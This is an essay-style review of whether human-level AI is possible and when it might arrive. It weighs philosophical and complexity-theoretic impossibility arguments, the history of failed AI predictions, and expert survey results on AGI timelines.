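As Dreyfus noted, the alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because of their method, not because the goal was impossible. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons, but the number of protons in its nucleus determines which element it is. Lead has 82 protons and gold has 79, so heating and mixing could not turn one into the other. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported experiments that physicists later showed had turned nitrogen into oxygen using fast particles. In 1941 physicists at Harvard made gold from mercury.

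In all these cases, people learned what was impossible from a theory that explained why certain attempts had to fail and how far the impossibility extended. The number of failures showed neither, and it looked much the same for transmuting metals as for squaring the circle. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible therefore needs an argument about what machines can do, and should say which machines it covers.

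### The brain as an existing case

Human-level intelligence already exists in nature, unlike the production of energy from nothing that inventors of perpetual motion machines sought. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. If it produces intelligence by physical processes alone, then some arrangement of matter can do what AGI is supposed to do. That would rule out the broadest form of impossibility, in which no physical system could have such abilities.

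Even if a purely physical system can think, two weaker forms of the claim that human-level AI is impossible remain open. A digital computer might be the wrong kind of machine, as Dreyfus thought, or people might never find out how to build the right one. Someone who believes that thinking requires a non-physical soul can also deny that a purely physical system can think, but would have to explain why injuries, drugs and lack of oxygen interfere with thinking so reliably.

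People who think AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon often accept that it is possible. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a demanding definition, roughly AI that does nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of a human and is widely used. They estimated the probability of ten conditions, such as inventing the algorithms (60%), bringing the running cost below $25 an hour (16%) and not being derailed by war (70%), with each estimate assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. They still wrote, "We agree AGI is possible", and thought it likely to arrive eventually.

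Their lowest figure, 16%, depends partly on their estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least a hundred thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate. If the brain does that much computation, AGI would be expensive for a long time, but the brain would still be an example of a system that does what AGI is meant to do.

### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers based two arguments on the example of the brain in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines. Both conclude that AI of at least human level will exist "before long", by which he meant within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

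The argument from emulation has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Emulating a brain means running a model of its parts that is detailed enough to behave as the brain does. An old objection to the third premise is that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so a simulated mind might not really think. This hardly matters for AGI, because a correct proof found by a simulated mathematician, unlike simulated rain, is real, whether or not the simulation experiences finding it.

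The second premise is more doubtful, because a brain could be a machine that nobody ever learns to copy. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986, and decades later researchers were still struggling to reproduce the worm's full behaviour in a computer. A wiring diagram does not specify how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Emulating it may still be possible, but showing that the brain is a machine is not enough to show that we can copy it.

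If the argument from emulation is sound, AGI is possible and emulation is one way to build it, though AGI might be built another way first. The first premise alone supports only the much weaker claim that intelligence does not require anything non-physical.

Chalmers's second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight, by keeping whatever variations helped animals to leave offspring. Engineers can plan, borrow ideas and discard a bad design before building it. Chalmers concludes that people should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence too.

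### Shulman and Bostrom on evolution

Some people argue that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a selection effect in this argument. However rarely intelligence evolves, any creature able to wonder about it must belong to a species in which it did evolve. Suppose intelligence appears on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a billion. In a large enough universe, people will be asking the question in both cases, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. We therefore may not be able to tell which case is ours from what we see on Earth.

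This weakens the claim that intelligence is easy to produce, but not the claim that it is physically possible, because evolution did produce it, whether through a common process or an extraordinary accident. If it was an accident, engineers trying to repeat what evolution did would probably need far more computation. Davidson's evolutionary anchor puts the computation of one evolutionary history at 10⁴¹ FLOP. If only one such history in a million produced intelligence, they would need 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average.

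To judge how readily intelligence evolves, Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that our own existence does not guarantee we would see. Octopuses and crows can solve puzzles and remember what they learn, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them had complex brains. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the abilities of these animals are some evidence that problem solving evolves fairly readily. But they don't show how likely the last step to human intelligence is, which has happened only once on Earth as far as anyone knows.

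The two authors concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument either moderately or not at all, depending on how people should reason about their own existence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can treat her survival as evidence because she could have worked out the odds beforehand. Nobody could have done that before intelligence evolved, so applying the same reasoning to our own origin is more controversial. Until philosophers settle this, the argument from evolution is better evidence that AGI is possible than that it is within reach.

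### A proof that learning is intractable

Several researchers have tried to explain why attempts to build human-level AI must fail, which a count of past failures can't do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. But they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by having it learn from examples.

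The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Her task is to find a program, below some maximum size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she needs to succeed only with some modest probability. The theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow far faster than the complexity of the situations.

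If the work doubled with every binary digit needed to describe a situation, for example, a 300-digit description would multiply the work by about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The formal result is that the task is NP-hard, which makes it intractable if no fast method exists for a large family of well-known hard problems. That assumption is standard but unproved.

The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs, each with a yes or no answer, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. The rest of the proof runs as follows:

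1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method of learning.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, the first case holds, and if it does not after enough attempts, the second does.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method of learning can't exist.

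Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any set of examples a computer can generate quickly, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. For instance, a cryptographic function can scramble its input so thoroughly that no feasible learning method could recover the rule. Human behaviour, by contrast, is highly structured. A person playing chess makes legal moves, and the scenes that people respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects.

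He also pointed out that the proof uses no facts about people. Someone could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and prove in the same way that no computer can learn to label them. Computers have been learning to do that since 2012. A similar substitution would prove that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey is intractable.

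A problem that is hard in general often has easy cases. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. Even for a network with three units, it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of its connections would classify a given set of examples correctly. Engineers can still train networks with billions of connections, because the theorem is about the worst possible set of examples and they rarely need a perfect fit.

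Van Rooij and her colleagues could try to repair their proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so the examples of human behaviour must contain some that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people carry out such procedures with pen and paper, and that the task may become much easier if the examples include what they wrote down. If the examples leave out a secret key, no method of learning can predict the encrypted message, but another human couldn't either. He claims that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

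The reply shows that the theorem fails as a proof about AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer from the theorem that existing systems cannot match human behaviour even slightly better than chance. But language models correctly predict the next word of a human text, out of tens of thousands of possibilities, far more often than chance would allow. This success can refute the inference about today's systems, but not the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns ever more complex situations and any one system has a fixed size.

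Even a sound version of the theorem would rule out only one method of building human-level AI, which is learning to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and her colleagues describe the goal as possible in principle but infeasible. A system could do every task as well as a person without behaving like one. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. The theorem also does not cover a copy of a brain made by scanning it, since a scan contains far more than examples of behaviour.

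### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued more ambitiously in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), in a favourable review, called theirs "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI" and ranked it with famous earlier arguments by Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can reproduce a mathematician's insight. Searle had argued that a program could give the right answers in Chinese without understanding them. Even if Searle was right, that would not rule out AGI defined by what a system can do.

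Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only carry out a mathematical model, and that people can't obtain an adequate model of a complex system. By a complex system they mean one that keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, whose parts change roles, and whose behaviour has no stable pattern. They count the human brain as such a system, along with the societies and natural environments in which people use their brains. They conclude that no computer, however fast, will ever do what a brain does.

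The central technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a non-ergodic example, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake has an average value of about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents left, so the average is a very poor prediction of what will happen to any one player.

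They apply this to machine learning, which tunes a program on past examples and relies on future cases coming from the same source. If human life keeps producing situations that differ from all earlier ones, excellent results on old examples do not guarantee good results on new ones. This weakness is real, but it shows only that success is not guaranteed, while their conclusion requires the much stronger claim that success is impossible.

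Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument that a computer could emulate a brain. Its strongest version uses a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around them, and nobody could make the measurements needed to get this information. They are materialists and do not claim that a brain would be uncomputable if someone had all of it.

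The main question is how much of this detail intelligence depends on. Landgrebe and Smith think it depends on the whole system, and they note that drugs that disturb only part of the brain's working impair thought. That shows that some disturbances matter. But people keep thinking while molecules move at random, cells die and body temperature changes, so much of the detail can't be essential.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) made a related objection in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Predicting where a particular hurricane will reach land requires a very accurate model of that hurricane, but simulating a realistic hurricane requires only a model of how hurricanes behave in general. Copying a particular person's brain is like predicting the path of a particular hurricane, while building AGI is like simulating a realistic one. So even if nobody can copy a living person, people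 might still build another system with human-level intelligence.

Simon also doubted that humans meet the standard set for machines. People don't predict storms or stock markets well, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. A machine can use such models too, and human-level intelligence doesn't require it to cope with the world better than humans do. Landgrebe and Smith still hold that an exact simulation of one brain would not solve the problem of predicting an open environment. But by their own account, the brain responds well to new situations without such predictions, so an exact simulation should do the same.

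In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objected to drawing conclusions about all methods from the limits of present ones. Landgrebe and Smith's book often argues that "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model can't describe the brain. As in the alchemist's case, this shows at most that AGI is impossible with those methods, and the book contains no proof that others can't exist. Inferring "nobody ever will" from "nobody knows how" is close to the argument from past failure that a theory was supposed to replace. Rapaport also noted that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

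Landgrebe and Smith don't treat disappointing results as proof that human-level AI is impossible. They argue that many benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because the questions or answers have leaked into the training data, but they accept that a flawed test is no evidence that the ability is missing. They make one testable prediction, that tests built from new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training.

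As worded, this prediction already looks doubtful, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a benchmark's environments have fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a busy street, and that their argument was always about open environments. The score is therefore weaker evidence against their main thesis than against this prediction. Sustained success by robots or AI managers in changing surroundings would be more direct evidence against the thesis.

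If Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, it would rule out much more than the theorem about learning does, because it would exclude emulation, learning and any other method that runs a model on a computer. But it would not rule out every kind of intelligent artificial system. Simon mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living brain cells grown in a laboratory, which have the complexity that they say a computer lacks. An intelligent system built from such cells would be artificial but would not be a mathematical model of a brain.

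## What failed predictions about AI show

Many people who doubt that AGI is near offer no theory of why machines must fail, but argue that experts have promised human-level AI since the 1950s and have been wrong every time. The Conversation's *We’ve been here before*, for example, compares today's confidence with that of Frank Rosenblatt, who thought in 1958 that his Perceptron, an early neural network, was the foundation for a conscious, humanlike machine. What these failures show depends on what people predicted, and the most quoted predictions are less clear than they look.

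### Simon and Minsky

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates the sentence to 1960, which puts the deadline in 1980. People usually quote it from Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, which would put the deadline in 1985.

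Muehlhauser, who reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, solving some unusual problems and serving customers face to face. But a person can have a comparative advantage at a job that a machine could also do, if the machine saves more labour elsewhere. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines could do, and no machine in 1985 could do most human work.

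A more extreme forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, may not have been his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and decades later he said that Darrach had made it up. His first denial is fairly credible because he made it before the forecast had time to fail.

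Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach while he was researching it, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon alone for months with the right equipment.

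Even if we disregard the *Life* quotation, Minsky was too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

### How common early optimism was

Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, but opinion was divided even then. Most early publications on AI contain no prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever arose.

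The optimists also failed to convince some of their listeners. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy told him that Pierce's general picture was almost completely false. Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce, who did not claim to be an expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

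In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% chose twenty years or less, and 42% chose more than fifty years, which was right if AGI still does not exist.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. In 1984, during the boom, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against raising expectations too high.

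Experts probably have not always predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon. Muehlhauser found that the main collection of dated predictions contains only three made by individuals from 1971 to 1992. He calls his review incomplete and unsystematic, however, so he may have missed some forecasts.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built that collection by searching for predictions about AI published since 1950. They found 257. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

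Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of several experts' answers. If someone gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He sometimes had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts, was that it would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They had expected this, because people develop good judgment mainly on tasks that they repeat and that give them quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the arrival of AGI until it happens.

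They also found that their data did not support the suspicion that forecasters choose dates just before their own deaths, hoping that AI will save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

### The missing experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" there, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

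As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert, while one who gave only an opinion counted as an expert. Five people, including Hans Moravec and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. The similarity between the groups' predictions is therefore not surprising.

Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation. The table combines his results with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions and several other kinds of entry.

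| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although the last two medians rest on only six people each. AGI researchers may expect earlier dates because they know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection makes median dates too early by around two decades. People with exciting forecasts are also more likely to publish them, and the paper estimates that this makes the dates too early by less than another decade. These are rough guesses, but they are a reason to move published dates later rather than discard them.

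Another weakness of AI Impacts' collection is that, according to Muehlhauser, about 70% of its 65 predictions come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social circles might have found different predicted dates.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also examined the 15 predictions that had already failed and found them similar to the whole collection. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions that AI will arrive soon are the first to fail, so the failed ones are not a fair sample.

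Suppose that thirty people in 1980, thirty in 1990 and thirty in 2000 predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Each time, ten said it would take ten years, ten said twenty and ten said thirty. If it has not arrived by the end of 2010, all thirty of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with twenty of the twenty-year ones and ten of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions are a third of the total but half of the failures. So if forecasters never change their habits, failed predictions should have shorter timelines on average than the rest. In the real predictions, the two groups had similar timelines, so forecasters' habits have probably changed.

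In a fairer comparison, AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The chance of that happening by luck is about 1.6%.

If people predict decade after decade that AGI is about the same number of years away, they may be paying little attention to what is happening in AI. But a constant forecast can also be reasonable. Someone who is sure that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should always say that there is an even chance of it within twenty years. If she had believed this since 1956, however, she would have thought there was only a 9% chance of seventy years passing without AGI, so she should now suspect that her annual figure is too high.

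Good's predictions show that kind of correction. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to tackle the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine for about 1994. Over eight years, his date had moved sixteen years later. This need not have been an excuse, since it is the same rate as in Davidson's model, where each year of failure delays the median arrival by two years.

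Other forecasters have moved their dates closer. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In about four years, his expected wait fell from around fifty years to about five rather than staying fixed, though he may still be wrong.

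### What a missed date counts against

Simon did not attach a probability to his forecast. Suppose that a theory like his implied a 90% chance of human-level AI by 1985, while a rival theory implied a 0% chance. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, which had a probability of 10% under the optimistic theory and 100% under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the rival, so someone who began with even odds should now give the optimistic theory a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

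The rival theory does not have to be that AGI is impossible. Suppose that in 1960 a person gave 60% to the optimistic theory, 35% to the theory that AGI was possible but certain to take longer, and 5% to impossibility. After 1985 the optimistic theory keeps a tenth of its weight, and the other two keep all of theirs:

| Theory | Probability in 1960 | Chance of no AGI by 1985 | Probability after 1985 |
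|---|---|---|---|
| AGI probably arrives by 1985 | 60% | 10% | 13% |
| AGI is possible but takes longer | 35% | 100% | 76% |
| AGI is impossible | 5% | 100% | 11% |

Impossibility has become more likely, but only because the optimistic theory has become less likely. A longer wait is still seven times as likely as impossibility, as it was in 1960. In "Past developments and present capabilities", the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise held that overly optimistic predictions in the past do not show that AI is impossible. The missed date shows that AGI was harder than the optimists thought, but not how much harder.

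Forecasters also lose more credibility when a confident prediction fails. A theory that gave a 99% chance of success by 1985 would have lost credibility by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy's 1977 guess that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". That guess has lost almost no credibility since, but it was also of little use to anyone who had to plan for AGI.

Counting the absence of AGI twice would be a mistake. Someone who has lowered her estimate because seventy years have passed without AGI has already taken into account that none arrived by 1985. Simon's prediction that it would arrive by then adds only that a well-informed researcher could badly underestimate the obstacles, and researchers in 2026 may be underestimating other obstacles.

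Sometimes people can identify the belief that misled forecasters. According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, young AI scientists in the 1950s and 1960s believed that the essence of great chess would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. On that theory, solving chess meant solving most of AI. Deep Blue's victory refuted the theory because the program could do nothing but play chess. Any missed date was weaker evidence against it, since the delay might only have meant that chess was hard.

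### People who said machines could not

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Writers who claim that people once thought a task impossible for machines often don't say who thought so or when. For instance, AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* makes this claim about beating champions at chess and Go but names no one who held that view. Some cases are better documented.

Muehlhauser summarises a 1961 book against machine intelligence by the librarian Mortimer Taube. Taube argued that the parts of one language do not correspond one to one with those of another, so translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, although he admitted that some programs had learned to play games such as draughts. Today's language models learn from text and translate well enough for millions of people to rely on them. Taube was right that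 matching words one to one would not work, but machines had other ways to translate.

In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) quoted two researchers who had noticed that people often cannot say how they classify what they see. Burck nevertheless thought that a researcher must specify the method before a machine could do the same, though he did not claim that machines would never do it. Since 2012, computers have been learning to label photographs without anyone writing down how people do it.

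In the latest example, from October 2025, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. It is too early to judge that forecast. But Bouchard also expected no rapid improvement at agentic tasks, in which an AI system takes many actions to reach a goal, and said models were sure to fail at using a computer and playing an unfamiliar video game. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra scored well at operating a computer and in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. Those environments are simpler than most commercial video games, so Bouchard was not wrong about everything, but progress was much faster than the post suggested.

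Dreyfus's doubts about chess and Terence Tao's guess about the Riemann hypothesis were errors of the same kind. But sceptics have often been right. In 2016 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely, wrote that cars that drive without human supervision would not be close to commercial use by 2021, because there were too many unusual situations on the road. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count this prediction as a success.

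### Whether the errors cancel out

Optimists and sceptics were mostly wrong about different things, so their errors do not cancel out. The optimists expected human-level AI too early, while the sceptics underestimated machines at single tasks such as translation, chess and labelling photographs. Machines that do these tasks may still be far from human-level AI, so the sceptics' mistakes do not show that it is near. The optimists' mistakes do not show that it is far off either, because someone who wrongly predicted it by 1985 could still be right to predict it by 2035.

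Chess allows a direct comparison between an optimistic prediction and a skeptical one. In 1957 Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus doubted that digital computers could get that far without human help. Averaging the two predictions could not have produced the right date, because Dreyfus questioned the method without giving a date.

Whether predictions are too early or too late also depends on the area of AI. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the surveyed experts expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly.

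Sceptics have been right every time about AGI itself, but their record provides no evidence beyond the fact that AGI has not arrived. Someone who has said every year since 1956 that AGI will not arrive within ten years has now been right about sixty times. She would have the same record whether AGI were going to arrive in 2030 or in 2300.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any predicted date. This also applies to sceptics. If someone is confident that AGI will arrive between 2080 and 2120, becoming less certain means giving more probability to the 2030s as well as to the 2200s. A history of bad forecasts is therefore a reason to be less confident that AGI is far off, as well as less confident that it is near.

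### "People have always said this"

Suppose an expert in 2026 says that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. The usual reply, that experts have always said so, shows at most that the expert's opinion is worthless as evidence. If experts would say "ten years" just as often whether AGI was near or not, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing the prediction should not change a person's estimate. It should make her think AGI is further away only if experts are more likely to predict AGI soon when it is far off than when it is near, and nothing in the record suggests this.

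Most forecasts also come with reasons, which people can check even if they do not trust the forecaster. An old forecast's failure counts against a new one to the extent that both depend on the same assumption.

Assumptions about computing power have changed. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The early failures are good evidence against the belief that AGI needs very little computation. Forecasters in 2026 do not have to rely on that belief, because they have machines far more powerful than any smartphone.

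The first-step fallacy, by contrast, is still common. The failure of the chess theory is a good reason to be suspicious when Elon Musk infers superintelligence from a mathematical proof. It is a weaker reason to doubt a forecast based on progress at many unrelated tasks.

Forecasters also still extrapolate from past trends. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early example by the American historian Henry Adams. He concluded from the rate at which coal production doubled that human thought accelerated in the same regular way. In 1909, he wrongly predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

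Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on people's views of how technology develops over time. If so, a forecast based on METR's measurements may share a weakness with Adams's, because both assume that a curve will keep its shape. The measurements are still much better evidence than coal production, because METR tests what AI systems can do, whereas Adams had to assume that coal production was related to thought. In both cases, it is uncertain how long the trend will last.

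Recent failures are more relevant than Simon's, because they involve people and methods that are still influential. Bouchard lists several. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. Companies also expected self-driving cars to be widespread long before now. These examples are a fair reason to distrust short deadlines from the same people. But Hinton's forecast was about jobs. Hospitals may keep radiologists for legal reasons, or for the parts of their work that do not involve reading scans, so its failure is weaker evidence about what AI can do.

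In a reply to Bouchard, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked readers to imagine hearing in 2018 that an obscure method would, within seven years, produce systems that passed doctoral exams in every field and solved new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that most would have called this extremely unlikely, but it happened. Bouchard answered that rapid progress is not the same as reaching AGI, which language models had not done in those seven years. Both are right. Byrnes's example shows that a new method can change the field within seven years, but it does not show that AGI will arrive that quickly.

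A reader who is unsure how closely a new forecast resembles the old ones can weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that his reasoning is no better than Simon's, in which case she would use the 2.6% from Davidson's model. Otherwise, she would accept his figure. Her estimate is then 70% × 2.6% + 30% × 60%, or about 20%, which is a third of his figure but almost eight times the model's. To stay at 2.6%, she would have to be certain that his reasoning is worthless. She cannot learn that from Simon's mistakes without examining the forecaster's reasoning.

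## How forecasters weigh the track record against expert surveys

A single forecaster may reason no better than Herbert Simon did, so people who want a date for AGI often survey many researchers. The researchers usually give much earlier dates than past failure alone suggests. Forecasters who take both the surveys and the track record seriously have to decide how much weight to give each.

### The AI Impacts surveys

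AI Impacts, the project that collected the mathematical conjectures, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. From 2023, AI Impacts also contacted authors from four other conferences and journals.

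The main question Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was about "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. This is a higher standard than AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to beat people on both quality and cost.

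AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

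The researchers calculated these dates from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, so no respondent had seen GPT-6 Astra when they answered. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

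A low response rate is a problem if people with unusual opinions are more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives reasons to think this effect was small in 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The clearest timing bias her team found makes the survey's dates slightly too late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

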